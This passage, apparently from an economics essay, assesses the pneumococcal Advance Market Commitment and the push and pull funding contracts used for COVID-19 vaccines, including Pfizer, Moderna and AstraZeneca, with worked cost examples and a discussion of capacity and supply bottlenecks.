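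A larger first award would also have been risky for suppliers. Gavi and UNICEF consistently overestimated demand, and countries sometimes bought up to 20% less in a year than they had said they would. Production teams at the two companies began to trust the forecasts less. Almost no purchases were guaranteed, so a firm that had built for the full 200 million doses could have ended up with an idle plant. In Snyder and colleagues' model, this risk drove suppliers away. UNICEF could have reduced it by guaranteeing more of the early orders, as Gavi did for Pfizer in 2013.

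### The comparison with rotavirus

Children in poor countries might have received the pneumococcal vaccine almost as soon without the AMC. To estimate the AMC's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared the vaccine's spread with that of the vaccine against rotavirus, a major cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. Gavi supported both over roughly the same years, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC.

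One comparison of the pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines divides each vaccine's coverage in Gavi's countries by its coverage worldwide. A ratio of one means that poor countries have caught up with the world average. The comparison counts from 2008 for pneumococcus and 2006 for rotavirus, which it gives as the years the vaccines were first introduced anywhere. The pneumococcal vaccine reached a ratio of one almost five years faster.

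They then asked how many children would have gone without the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread at the rotavirus pace:

Missed children = Σ (P_G/P_W − R_G/R_W) × P_W × N

P and R are coverage with the pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines, G is Gavi's countries, and W is the world. N is the number of infants in Gavi's countries, and the sum runs from the second to the tenth year after introduction. Suppose that in one year the pneumococcal ratio is 0.9, the rotavirus ratio is 0.5, world pneumococcal coverage is 40%, and Gavi's countries have 80 million infants. Multiplying the gap of 0.4 by 40% and by 80 million gives 12.8 million children for that year. With the real figures for all nine years, the total is 67 million children. At three doses per child and 0.063 years of healthy life per dose, the loss is more than 12 million years of healthy life.

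This method attributes every difference between the two rollouts to the AMC, but other factors also differed. An earlier rotavirus vaccine had caused a rare but serious bowel problem, which led WHO to restrict the ages at which infants could receive the later ones. WHO recommended the pneumococcal vaccine worldwide in 2007, after a well-funded campaign had documented how many children the disease killed, and twenty-six countries applied for it before any vaccine had qualified for the AMC. Gavi had also learned from its earlier rollouts. Other differences favored the rotavirus vaccine, which was cheaper to make and required only two doses for most children, so it should have been easier to introduce. The rotavirus vaccine also had worse shortages, but a comparison of two vaccines can't show whether those were bad luck or exactly what an AMC prevents.

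The comparison is also rough because its result depends on the starting dates. The seven-strain pneumococcal vaccine had been available since 2001, and counting from then would add seven years to the pneumococcal side, turning a lead of almost five years into a lag of about two. The later date is defensible, because the older vaccine was designed for the strains common in rich countries, and the rotavirus count also leaves out the earlier vaccine with the safety problem.

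Comparisons with other vaccines are, if anything, more favorable to the AMC. The vaccines against yellow fever and human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, spread through Gavi's countries even more slowly than the rotavirus vaccine. Boston Consulting Group used Hib as a second comparison and found that 19 countries had introduced that vaccine in its first six years, the same number as for rotavirus, compared with 53 for pneumococcus. It also compared Gavi's countries with the 50 countries just too rich to qualify for the AMC. Pneumococcal coverage was 1.7 times as high in Gavi's countries as in the richer group, while rotavirus coverage was lower. This is useful evidence that something beyond Gavi's usual support raised pneumococcal coverage. The cause might still have been the WHO recommendation or strong demand for this vaccine, and according to Gavi's final evaluation,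 demand would plausibly have been high without an AMC.

The health estimate assumes a fixed benefit per dose, based on older data. Pneumococcal disease had been declining in poor countries for two decades before the AMC began, so this assumption probably overstates what the later doses achieved. The AMC very likely sped up the rollout, but the figure of 67 million children is probably a generous estimate of its effect.

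Few of the people who have assessed the scheme were independent of it. Kremer, Levin and Snyder helped to design it, and Gavi commissioned both the Boston Consulting Group evaluation and the final one. Even the critics have had to rely on this material. MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, based its critique on Gavi's annual reports and two of Gavi's evaluations.

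### Did the donors overpay?

MSF Access Campaign credited the pilot with some success, but it objected when Gavi cited that record to support its plans for COVAX, the pooled scheme for buying COVID-19 vaccines. In June 2020 a Gavi official said the AMC had "now achieved everything it set out to do" (Gavi 2020). That claim seems inconsistent with the AMC's first objective, which was to accelerate vaccine development.

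Critics complain that the donors paid two large companies more than $1 billion for vaccines that were coming anyway. They are right if the money was a reward for research. The designers reply that it was always meant to secure supply, not to reward research. The companies had a vaccine but had not committed to making enough of it for the poorest countries, and the top-up paid for that commitment. This reply is convincing for Pfizer's expansion but weak for GSK's Singapore plant, which GSK had planned to supply these markets at prices close to the AMC's average.

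The price is harder to judge. A manufacturer with a $3.50 contract received $4.25 a dose, including an average top-up of 75 cents. Serum later accepted a tail price of $2, and industry experts put the cost of making one more dose at under $2. Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant figure was each firm's reservation price, the lowest it would accept, and that fear of setting a precedent for richer buyers could raise it. Manufacturers had good reason to worry about precedent, since most of their income was expected to come from other buyers. Forecasters expected Gavi's countries to take 68% of all doses between 2013 and 2025 but to provide only 12% of the revenue. In Latin America, lower-income countries were paying $12 or more a dose in 2019, and the US government paid $137.

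But the designers do not know the lowest prices the firms would have accepted. They acknowledge that at least one firm would probably have joined for less, since both kept supplying at lower prices even though one probably had much higher costs. The donors offered everyone the same terms because they wanted more than one supplier, which gave the lower-cost firm extra profit. So the donors probably overpaid somewhat, and the extra money helped them avoid relying on a single company.

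Light's 2005 warning that an AMC would not secure a lasting supply has held up less well, because GSK and Pfizer have both agreed to extend their prices beyond the ten years they were committed to.

The last complaint is that the scheme cost too much for each life it saved. Gavi spent $4 billion on the vaccine from 2009 to 2020, more than on any other, according to Stop Pneumonia's *The promise of reduced dose pneumococcal vaccination for children*. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that each year of healthy life gained cost $83 at the AMC's initial prices. Chen et al. (2024), in *Reevaluating the impact and cost effectiveness*, used newer evidence from poorer countries and estimated 851 international dollars, which are adjusted for local prices. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the newer one suggests the vaccine was much less cost-effective. Chen et al. also found that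 many lives were lost because the vaccine was introduced late and coverage was low, which supports paying for speed if the payment does bring vaccines sooner.

Whether the AMC was worth adding is a separate question from whether the vaccine was worth buying. Boston Consulting Group declined to calculate a return on the $1.5 billion because so many other things had affected the outcome. Kremer and colleagues argue that the vaccine was such good value that even a small chance of speeding it up would have justified the scheme. As a rough estimate from their figures, if the AMC caused the whole gap with rotavirus, it bought 12 million healthy years for $1.5 billion, or $125 each. This omits the ordinary price of the extra doses, which would raise the figure, and any gains after 2018, which would lower it.

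Kremer and colleagues' benchmark for good value was $1,638 per healthy year. By that standard, the AMC was worthwhile if it had at least about an 8% chance of causing the whole gap, so their argument holds. But if the donors could have bought healthy years elsewhere for $150 each, the chance would have had to be above 80%, and the rotavirus comparison is too weak to support that.

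## Who pays when the product fails

GSK and Pfizer had working pneumococcal vaccines when they signed their contracts, so their main risk was that countries would order too few doses. A company developing a COVID-19 vaccine in mid-2020 faced a more basic risk, because its product would probably fail in trials. Companies usually wait for trial results before building a factory. If the factory takes three months to build, waiting delays the first doses by three months, which does little harm to the company but a great deal to the public. Governments therefore wanted at-risk capacity, which is production capacity built before anyone knows whether the product works. They also wanted several companies to build it at once, since any one vaccine was likely to fail. Pull funding can achieve this, but it becomes expensive when the funder wants many uncertain projects to start together.

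### The break-even price

A company that gets paid only if it succeeds needs a reward large enough to make up for the times it fails. If it spends I on a factory, has a chance p of success and will then sell q doses, it breaks even when the price exceeds its production cost by

b = I / (p × q)

Halving the chance of success doubles the price the company needs.

*Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two firms, one with a 20% chance of success and the other with 5%. Each can build a factory for 100 million doses at a cost of $400 million, or $4 a dose. If firms are paid only when they succeed, the first needs $20 a dose to break even and the second needs $80. A buyer that could offer each firm its own price would expect to pay each one $400 million, the cost of its factory.

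But companies usually know their odds better than the buyer does, and the law may not allow different prices for the same product. If the buyer has to offer one price and wants both factories, it must offer $80. The second firm's odds set this price because it is the marginal candidate, the least promising project the buyer still wants to attract. The first firm can then expect $1.6 billion for a factory that cost it $400 million. The buyer's expected bill is $2 billion, compared with $800 million if it had paid for the factories directly. With the first firm alone, the expected bill would have been $400 million, so adding a second $400 million factory costs the buyer another $1.6 billion.

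### Five vaccine candidates

Athey, Castillo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a US programme that mixes push and pull in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (2022). Each company has to build enough capacity to make 250 million courses (each one person's full vaccination) in three months, or a billion a year. At $10 per annual course, this capacity costs $10 billion. The funder reimburses 85% of that whether or not the vaccine works. The company pays the other $1.5 billion and, if it succeeds, earns a bonus on its first 250 million courses.

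The example has five candidates, with odds estimated as of August 2020. Three had a 28.8% chance of success, an mRNA vaccine had 21.6%, and a protein-based vaccine had only 18.4%. The protein vaccine's odds set the bonus:

$1.5 billion / (0.184 × 250 million) ≈ $33 per course

The five chances add up to about 1.3 expected successes, each earning $8.25 billion in bonuses. Adding $42.5 billion in push funding brings the expected total to $53.2 billion, or $52.9 billion if the number of successes isn't rounded up from 1.264. Reimbursing the companies in full would cost $50 billion. Most of the difference is profit for the companies more likely to succeed. A company with a 28.8% chance would break even at $21 a course, so at $33 its expected profit is almost $900 million.

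Without any push funding, each company would have to risk the full $10 billion. Athey and colleagues do not price this case, but applying their formula to it raises the bonus to $217 a course and the expected total to about $69 billion.

| Scheme | Paid in advance | Bonus per course | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure push | $50 billion | None | $50 billion |
| 85% push, 15% pull | $42.5 billion | $33 | $53.2 billion |
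| Pure pull (calculated here from the same formula) | None | $217 | About $69 billion |

Pure pull costs $19 billion more than pure push and builds no additional factories. But the table is based on a factory cost of $10 billion, however the funder pays. If full reimbursement made companies so careless that their costs rose by more than about 37%, pure pull would be cheaper.

The bonuses in the table are also only large enough for the weakest company to break even. Companies investing in late-stage drug projects look for a return of about 20%, which would raise the bonuses by a fifth. That adds $2.1 billion to the mixed scheme, but nearly $14 billion to pure pull. But there are also savings. A company whose vaccine works already has a factory it would otherwise have to build later, and Athey and colleagues put the expected value of this at $7.1 billion for the five candidates. Some failed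 companies could also convert their factories to make a rival's vaccine. The example also assumes that companies earn nothing above production cost once the bonus period ends, so a smaller bonus would be enough if they expected profitable sales afterwards.

Ahuja and colleagues price a much larger programme for the whole world, with $280 billion of factories and a weakest candidate at 13.2%. They assume that companies will take part only if they expect to earn one and a half times their costs. With 85% push funding, the expected total is $350 billion. When they cut the push funding to $196 billion, the total rises to $418 billion. (They describe this as covering 60% of the cost, though $196 billion is 70% of $280 billion.)

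### A stake for the company

Paying for everything in advance is less attractive than these figures seem to suggest, because a company that gets all its money back has little reason to economise, improve its chance of success or stop when a project is going badly. Economists call this moral hazard. Full reimbursement also leads to adverse selection, where the offer attracts the applicants the funder least wants. Athey and colleagues worry about "hobbyist" entrants with no realistic prospects, and about promising companies outside the vaccine business that the funder doesn't know to approach. Fraud is another danger. *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation* (Sayed and Snyder, 2026) cites the US aid agency's $60 million push programme for a malaria vaccine, which suffered from theft and diversion of funds.

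Both groups of vaccine economists therefore recommend mostly push funding, with the company keeping a stake. A company with a 1% chance of success would accept full reimbursement, but it would stay out of the 85/15 scheme because it would have to risk $1.5 billion for an expected bonus of about $80 million. A larger stake would not change which companies enter, because the bonus would rise in proportion and a company would still need an 18.4% chance of success to break even.

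The stake does less to control waste. A company that wastes $100 million loses only $15 million. If it can inflate its bill by 18%, the funder's 85% covers everything it actually spent, leaving it with no stake. The 85% figure is a rule of thumb, and a funder that doubts it can audit the bills has reason to choose a lower one.

The bonus also rewards speed. It applies only to courses delivered on the accelerated schedule, so a company that builds half the capacity can earn only half the bonus, unlike with a plain top-up. At $33 a course, the bonus is far below what early vaccination is worth to the public. But Ahuja and colleagues argue against bonuses or penalties large enough to match that value, because a company cannot control everything that delays a vaccine. A trial may take longer because too few of its participants catch the disease. How much capacity a company installs, and when,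 is easier to predict and to write into a contract.

Setting a separate bonus for each company, based on its own odds of success, would cost much less than offering the same bonus to all. But the buyer would have to know those odds, and it learns most about them late in development, when building early saves less time.

The case for mostly push funding depends on the funder being able to see what its money buys. It can inspect a factory and check the equipment invoices, but it is much harder to judge what a research programme should cost, or which teams and lines of work deserve support. Ahuja and colleagues think a funder should rely mostly on pull funding when it has little money and faces a difficult research problem, as with a malaria vaccine in 2004. A limited budget cannot support every long shot, and pull funding screens most of them out. Ahuja's co-authors include Kremer and Glennerster,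 who proposed the AMC for malaria, so this preference for push in a pandemic does not come from opponents of pull funding.

### Paying only for failures

Governments could also promise to compensate companies whose vaccines fail. *Option-based guarantees to accelerate urgent, high-risk vaccines* (Manheim and Foster, 2021) proposes doing this with a put option, a right to sell something at an agreed price. A company would build its factory during the trials with its own or borrowed money. If the vaccine failed, the company could sell the factory and equipment to the government for, say, 90% of what it had spent, up to the cost it had estimated at the start. If the vaccine worked, the company would keep the factory and sell the vaccine as usual, and the government would pay nothing under the guarantee.

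The repayment could start at 95% and fall by one percentage point a month, to encourage companies to abandon bad projects early. To discourage unqualified applicants, the government could also charge a small fee for the option. Manheim and Foster expect such contracts to be quick to sign, because the audit happens only after a product fails. A small company could show the guarantee to lenders, and the government might recover some of its money by selling the equipment.

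They also say that the guarantee is certain to cost less than direct investment. In the five-candidate example, about 3.7 of the vaccines are expected to fail, so a 90% guarantee would cost about $34 billion, compared with $50 billion for pure push. But the successful companies would have to recover the whole cost of their factories from sales. If the same government is the only buyer, and the early courses have to cover that cost, it would pay about $52 billion in total. It would pay the same if it reimbursed 90% in advance and added a bonus. The guarantee saves the government money only to the extent that other customers or later sales help pay for the factories.

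One of the article's reviewers objected that the option is worth most to the companies most likely to fail, so it would attract the weakest candidates. The reviewer also feared that a company with a good vaccine might declare failure if the market became crowded. Manheim and Foster replied that a company would still lose a tenth of a very large investment, and that lenders would not finance a project they thought almost certain to fail. They expected public anger to deter a company from abandoning a vaccine that worked. Their reply about weak candidates is reasonable if the audit is strict. If a company can charge its ordinary running costs to the project, its loss shrinks, just as the 15% stake does when a company inflates its bill.

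The proposal also has a political weakness, since the public would see the government paying only for abandoned projects and unused factories. As of early 2021, Manheim and Foster knew of no government that had tried it. In their replies to reviewers, they conceded that just spending generously on COVID-19 vaccines was "potentially a better choice" and certainly simpler.

### When costs and odds are both hidden

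In the 85/15 example, the funder knows what a factory costs. Sayed and Snyder consider a funder that knows neither a company's costs nor its odds. It offers every company the same grant R for trying and the same prize x for succeeding. A company with cost c and chance p takes part if

R + p × x ≥ c

For a funder who wants a target probability of at least one success, the combination of funding with the lowest expected cost includes some pull funding, except in extreme cases.

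A prize is worth more to companies with better odds of success. Imagine a funder that already pays grants and has a little more to spend. Half the companies are weak, with a 10% chance of success, and half are strong, with a 50% chance. Costs are unrelated to odds. Raising the grant by $3 million is worth the same to every company, so it attracts equal numbers of weak and strong newcomers, whose average chance is 30%. A $10 million prize has the same average value, but it is worth $1 million to a weak company and $5 million to a strong one. It attracts about as many newcomers, but five out of six are strong, so their average chance is 43%.

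Prizes also overpay strong companies, as in the two-firm example, and the overpayment matters more as prizes grow. How costs vary among companies determines whether the cheapest mix also includes grants. If costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, prizes alone can be cheapest, provided the prize needed is smaller than that maximum.

If the funder can use only one method, push is cheaper when the funder needs a very high chance of success or has few companies to choose from. It then has to attract nearly all of them, including those with almost no chance of success, and by the break-even formula the prize a company needs grows without limit as its chance of success approaches zero. A grant, however, never has to exceed the highest cost any company faces. Pull is cheaper when the target is modest or there are many companies, because the funder needs only the best few. A government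 that urgently wants a vaccine and has only a handful of serious developers is close to the situation where push is cheaper.

This result seems more favorable to pull funding than the vaccine examples are, mainly because the grant is a flat sum, so companies with low costs profit from it. In the vaccine examples, the funder reimburses each company's actual costs. The model leaves out fraud, which would make push funding less attractive, and cash shortages, which would make pull funding less attractive.

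A funder offering prizes needs enough money on hand to pay every company that might succeed. With ten companies, each with an independent 20% chance of winning a $100 million prize, it expects to pay $200 million but must have $1 billion ready. Sayed and Snyder show that the funder needs the least money on hand if it sets aside a single pot and splits all of it equally among the companies that succeed. A pot of about $224 million would give each company the same expected reward as the separate prizes, because the chance of receiving the whole pot as the only winner makes up for the smaller shares when many companies succeed.

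Much of that saving disappears if the companies tend to succeed or fail together. Clancy and colleagues point out that approaches based on the same scientific assumption can all fail for the same reason, so backing several of them spreads the risk less than it seems to. If the ten companies were certain to all succeed or all fail, the pot would be split ten ways or go unspent, and the funder would need the full $1 billion again.

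## What the COVID-19 purchase contracts bought

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments tried push and pull funding on the same problem at the same time. Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme, signed contracts with six companies in 2020. The awards were worth about $12.8 billion for an initial 600 million doses, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. Five of the companies could receive money while their vaccines were still in trials, but Pfizer would receive none until it delivered an authorised vaccine.

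### Three contracts

Pfizer's July 2020 agreement was close to pure pull funding. The US government promised $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, or $19.50 each. Under the terms published in Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium* (2020), it would pay only for doses delivered after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised or approved the vaccine. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech paid for the trials and for working out how to make the vaccine at scale, and the US government would have owed them nothing if the vaccine had failed. However, Bown (2022) reports in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* that BioNTech received €475 million from Germany and the European Union (EU) for late-stage trials and European factories.

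Moderna had never brought a product to market and had no commercial factory, so it would have struggled to accept Pfizer's terms. The US government first funded its trials and early manufacturing work, awarding $430 million in April 2020, $53 million in May and $472 million in July. In August the government added a production contract for 100 million doses at $12.25 each, plus $3 a dose if the FDA authorised the vaccine by 31 January 2021. Moderna could collect payments as it reached agreed milestones, even before authorisation, and officials told GAO that this helped the company's cash flow. The government could have cancelled the contract if the vaccine had failed, but it would already have spent a large sum.

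The EU's agreement with AstraZeneca, also signed in August 2020, covered 300 million doses, with an option on 100 million more. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022), the EU made down payments to vaccine companies to cover part of their development costs and help them prepare factories. The down payment counted towards the price of the doses if regulators authorised the vaccine, but the EU might not get all of its money back if the vaccine failed.

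| Contract | When payment began | Who lost money if the vaccine failed |
|---|---|---|
| US and Pfizer, July 2020 | After authorisation, as doses arrived | Pfizer, BioNTech and BioNTech's European funders |
| US and Moderna, August 2020 | At agreed milestones, before authorisation | The US government, for trials and completed milestones |
| EU and AstraZeneca, August 2020 | With a down payment, before authorisation | The EU, for any down payment it could not recover, and AstraZeneca for the rest |

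Over the first 300 million doses, the payments that Bown lists come to roughly $20 a dose for both Moderna and Pfizer. Moderna's first 100 million doses were priced lower than Pfizer's, at $15.25 each with the bonus, but they cost about $24.80 each when the earlier awards for trials and manufacturing are included. For the next 200 million, Moderna charged about $17 a dose and Pfizer about $20. The US government therefore paid about as much per dose when it funded Moderna's research separately as when it let Pfizer recover its costs through the price. The main financial difference was who would have lost money if the trials had failed.

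The push money also bought information and some control. The five companies that took it allowed officials into their factories, where government experts helped train workers and obtain equipment. They also agreed to license their formulas and know-how to another manufacturer if they went bankrupt or decided to stop production, but this clause did not apply to a company that was trying to produce vaccine and failing. Pfizer accepted neither condition. A Pfizer executive told Congress that the company had refused development money so that it could move as fast as possible, according to NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (2021).

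### Vaccines that failed or came late

By the end of 2021, the FDA had not authorised three of the six vaccines. According to Bown's list, the US contracts for those three were worth about $5.4 billion: $2.1 billion for Sanofi and GSK's joint vaccine, $1.7 billion for Novavax's and $1.6 billion for AstraZeneca's. The government may have lost less than that, because it could cancel a contract and pay only for work already done. AstraZeneca's vaccine was also widely used in other countries.

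The US programme paid for fewer failures than economists' estimates had implied. Athey and colleagues had given even the best candidates less than a 29% chance of success, but four of the programme's six candidates eventually received US authorisation and a fifth received the European equivalent. Officials may have had better information than the economists, or the estimates may have been too pessimistic.

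The government also appears to have honoured its contracts with the companies whose vaccines it did not use. During the 2009 flu pandemic, some governments withdrew funding as the danger passed, and companies could not recover what they had spent. Honouring the contracts in 2021 should make companies more likely to trust future purchase commitments.

Some of the money went into factories that produced little usable vaccine. In 2012 the United States set up two centres to keep vaccine capacity in reserve. One of them, run by Emergent BioSolutions, made the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines until March 2021, when poor manufacturing practices forced it to close for four months. About 300 million doses were wasted because they were contaminated or expired.

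By the end of 2021, the EU had made more than €2.55 billion in down payments, much of it for vaccines that worked. It also backed the German company CureVac, which built a supply chain for a billion doses before its vaccine failed in trials. Nobody converted that supply chain to make a successful vaccine.

### Why a fixed price buys little speed

All three contracts set a fixed price per dose. A larger plant brings the money in sooner but does not increase the total, as with a plain top-up. Athey and colleagues describe an example by Eric Budish and Christopher Snyder in which a company has a contract to vaccinate a billion people at $40 each. The company earns $40 billion whether it takes a month or a year, but delivering in a month requires twelve times as much capacity, which the company has to pay for.

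Even a more modest expansion would lose money. Suppose capacity costs $10 per annual course, as in the five-candidate example, and the company's cost of capital is 10% a year. A plant that can fill the order in a year costs $10 billion. Doubling its size costs another $10 billion but brings the average payment forward by only three months, which is worth about $1 billion to the company. Unless the company had another use for the larger plant later, the price would have to rise from $40 to $400 per course for the expansion to pay for itself. A fixed price also gives the company little reason to build before its trials are over.

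This reasoning assumes that the company's total sales are fixed, but a fast supplier may win orders from slower ones. Athey and colleagues expect that incentive to be weak in a pandemic, when all vaccines are scarce. The EU's later purchases suggest it was not negligible. In May 2021 the EU ordered 900 million doses from Pfizer and BioNTech, with an option on 900 million more, and the European Commission said it had relied on them so heavily because they could supply doses dependably. Pfizer's early deliveries therefore helped it win a much larger contract, even though its earlier contracts had paid nothing extra for speed.

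### Deadlines that slipped

A buyer could instead set a deadline, but the delivery dates in Pfizer's US contract were only estimates. Pfizer had to make "diligent efforts" to meet them but was not liable for delays caused by new data, regulatory guidance, manufacturing problems or other risks outside its control.

When Pfizer announced the deal, it hoped to make up to 100 million doses worldwide by the end of 2020 (Pfizer, 2020). The contract projected 40 million for the United States, and in late summer Pfizer told officials to expect 50 million. By early December it forecast 22 million, and in the end it released 16 million. Paul Mango, a senior health official, told NPR that the government had no leverage because it could hardly refuse late doses from the only company with an authorised vaccine.

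Mango also complained that Pfizer had concealed the problem, which Pfizer denied. The contract required Pfizer to report on production weekly and to try to warn the government of anything likely to change the schedule by a week or more. But officials had no specific right to check the company's explanations and, unlike elsewhere, they were not in its factories every day.

Pfizer caught up fairly quickly. It had supplied more than 90 million doses by the end of March 2021, compared with 100 million under the original schedule. Some delay was unavoidable, since the schedule assumed authorisation by the end of October and the FDA granted it on 11 December. Still, the shortfall came during a severe winter wave, when the doses would have been especially valuable.

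AstraZeneca delivered only a third of the EU's 300 million doses by the contract's deadline, while it continued to fill orders in Britain. The European Court of Auditors found that none of the EU's eight advance purchase agreements gave the buyer priority, unlike the US and British agreements. The auditors' comments in The Brussels Times' *The European Commission improved the procurement of vaccines during the pandemic* suggest that this left the Commission with little choice but to sue. One legal question was whether AstraZeneca had made its "best reasonable efforts".

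The EU asked a court to penalize AstraZeneca €10 per dose for each day of delay. The judge relaxed the deadlines and capped the total penalty at €10 per dose. For 200 million late doses, the penalty the EU wanted would have grown by €2 billion a day, while the cap would have limited the total to €2 billion. That was far less than the delay cost the public, since the EU's vaccination campaign depended heavily on AstraZeneca.

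A tougher judge could not have solved the problem, because AstraZeneca would have gone bankrupt before it could pay for all the harm. Very large bonuses for early delivery would avoid bankruptcy but might tempt companies to sacrifice quality. Moderna's bonus was smaller, at $300 million for 100 million doses, and the company earned it six weeks before the deadline. But the bonus rewarded early authorisation rather than early delivery, and Moderna already had strong reasons to finish its trials quickly.

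The EU added delivery penalties to later contracts. By then some companies were already producing vaccine in large quantities, so they could promise dates with more confidence. Penalties are harder to use at the start of a pandemic, when no company knows how quickly its factories can produce vaccine.

### Paying for capacity instead of doses

Athey and colleagues recommend that buyers contract for dedicated capacity. The buyer pays for a production line before the company builds it, and in return gets first claim on its output.

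Suppose a factory makes 10 million courses a month and two countries have ordered 60 million each. The country served first gets its last course after six months, and the second after twelve. If the second country pays for priority, the two swap places. If it pays for another production line of the same size, both can have their full orders in six months, and the two lines can then supply other countries.

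The US government's development contract with Moderna, published by HHS, the US health department, called for enough manufacturing capacity to make 100 million doses by 2021. The government also paid a Michigan company to reserve and expand its capacity for filling vials. But reserving capacity does not guarantee usable vaccine, as the Emergent plant showed.

In July 2021 the United States missed a chance to use its buying power to expand capacity further. It ordered 500 million doses from Pfizer for poorer countries, at a cost of $3.5 billion. The order does not appear to have required Pfizer to expand its factories, so it mainly secured a place in the delivery queue.

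The United States lost its early lead in production in 2021. It was the first country outside China to make 100 million doses available, in February, but the EU's cumulative output overtook it in May and India's in June. By the end of the year, European plants had made more than 2.5 billion doses, Indian plants 1.6 billion and American plants about 1 billion. Bown thinks the US contracts may have contributed to the loss of the lead. The contracts gave the US government all the early doses made in the United States, and companies did not know when they could start exporting, so they had a reason to expand in Europe instead. Companies everywhere also had little reason to build enough capacity to end the pandemic quickly, because much of it would sit idle afterward.

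### Bags, pumps and priority orders

Paying for a new production line only helps if the company can get the equipment and materials to run it, and during 2021 many companies could not. ABEC, which makes disposable bags for the tanks used in vaccine production, said in May that many customers reported waiting ten to twelve months for bags. Manufacturers also ran short of the tiny fat particles that carry the active ingredient in mRNA vaccines. A fire at one American factory delayed deliveries of another raw material by four to ten weeks.

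The US government responded with priority-rated contracts under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. A supplier must fill rated orders before ordinary ones. A vaccine company with a rated contract must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, and they must pass it on to theirs. But companies need special approval to use the rating for production equipment, and the government cannot force a supplier to accept rated orders for more than it produced over the previous two years.

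Pfizer kept control of its operations by refusing a rated contract in July 2020. It later had trouble getting supplies, perhaps because the other vaccine companies had priority, and its chief executive asked the government for help. Pfizer received a rating in December, and in February 2021 the government extended it to filtration equipment and filling pumps.

A priority rating determines who gets a scarce part but does not increase the supply. One rated order forced Catalent, which fills vials, to break a contract for a drug that treats thyroid eye disease. Foreign manufacturers also complained, and the head of the Serum Institute of India accused the United States of imposing an export embargo. There was no embargo, but the dispute helped lead the United States to remove the ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax, and Sanofi and GSK in June 2021.

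The ratings may even have prolonged the shortages. Suppliers cannot charge more for rated orders than for ordinary ones, which can weaken the incentive to expand when demand surges. Bown raises this possibility but does not measure the effect. Several suppliers did announce expansions, though, like the vaccine companies, they worried that demand would collapse after the pandemic.

The vaccine companies' own choices could also make shortages worse. AstraZeneca planned to use the same equipment and materials in about twenty plants around the world. This may have kept the vaccine consistent, but it made the plants depend on the same suppliers.

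A more direct solution is to pay suppliers to expand. In October 2020 the US government gave Cytiva, a major supplier to vaccine companies, $32 million to increase its output of bags, tanks and other materials. That was about 0.25% of the $12.8 billion in vaccine awards, and Bown thinks it was probably too small.

Officials also had trouble working out whom else to pay. No company had made an mRNA vaccine on a commercial scale before, and the government may not have known who supplied Pfizer until it signed the December contract. In Europe, the Commission did not fully analyse the supply chain until it had signed most of its contracts, and it set up a task force to help with manufacturing only in February 2021.

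### How much the guarantees contributed

Vaccines usually take 10 to 15 years to develop, while the first COVID-19 vaccines took about one. Purchase guarantees can explain only a small part of that difference, because much of the science came before them. In 2013 the US military's research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million for work on mRNA, and government scientists later helped develop Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Regulators also reviewed trial data as it arrived, and companies combined or overlapped stages they would normally complete one after another.

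Pfizer and BioNTech began vaccine trials in Germany in April 2020 and in the United States in May, well before the US government signed its contract in July. Pfizer also announced in May that it would spend $150 million to make room for the vaccine in its factories. The contract cannot have caused any of this, although the prospect of one might have. According to Moncef Slaoui, the scientific head of Operation Warp Speed, Pfizer wanted an assurance from the beginning that a working vaccine would have a market. But it could also expect most rich countries to want such a vaccine, whatever the United States promised.

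The contracts probably did more for manufacturing. By the end of April 2021, Americans had access to more than 250 million doses, which Bown partly credits to investments made before authorisation. The argument is most convincing for Moderna, which had no commercial factory and needed cash long before it could sell anything.

The US government gave Pfizer only a promise to buy its vaccine, while it gave Moderna money in advance. The FDA authorised the two vaccines a week apart, and by the end of February 2021 Pfizer had supplied 48 million doses and Moderna 55 million. The form of payment may still have mattered, because the companies had different resources. Pfizer had its own factories, enough money to take the risk and a partner with European subsidies, while Moderna had to hire other companies to make its vaccine. The results fit the idea that a promise can be enough for a large company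 while a start-up needs cash, but two companies are too few to confirm it.

The promise to buy gave the government some influence over Pfizer's research. Slaoui wanted all the companies to design their trials so that officials could compare the results, and Pfizer objected that it was not taking government money. Slaoui replied that the company would have to cooperate if it wanted the purchase commitment.

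## What more early capacity would have been worth

A government that pays for capacity instead of doses still has to decide how much to buy. During the pandemic, a team of economists that included Amrita Ahuja, Susan Athey, Michael Kremer and Christopher Snyder concluded that governments were buying far too little. The team urged rich countries to invest a combined $100 billion or more, and met "sticker shock" everywhere it went. It made its case in several papers with overlapping authors and shared assumptions, so the papers' agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

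### A trillion dollars a month

Athey and colleagues start with a simple example. A pandemic costs the world $1 trillion a month for two years, or $24 trillion in all. Regulators approve a vaccine at the start, and the harm ends once 70% of the world has received it. If companies wait for approval before building their factories, they lose three months. The factories then need 21 months to make enough vaccine, at about 3.2 billion courses a year.

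Countries vaccinate the most vulnerable people first, so the harm falls fastest at the beginning. Halfway through the campaign, three quarters of it has gone. On the curve that Athey and colleagues use, a campaign of T months lets through a third of the harm that T months without a vaccine would have caused. If vaccinations begin after W months, the total harm in trillions of dollars is

W + T/3

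| Policy | Wait (months) | Campaign (months) | Harm suffered | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build after approval | 3 | 21 | $10 trillion | $14 trillion |
| Build during trials | 0 | 21 | $7 trillion | $17 trillion |
| Build twice as much during trials | 0 | 10.5 | $3.5 trillion | $20.5 trillion |

Building during the trials therefore saves $3 trillion, and doubling the factories saves another $3.5 trillion. By the same formula, a second doubling would save only $1.75 trillion. People at the back of the queue gain most from extra capacity. If the queue is a year long, doubling capacity gets the last person vaccinated six months sooner, but someone who would have waited one month gains only two weeks.

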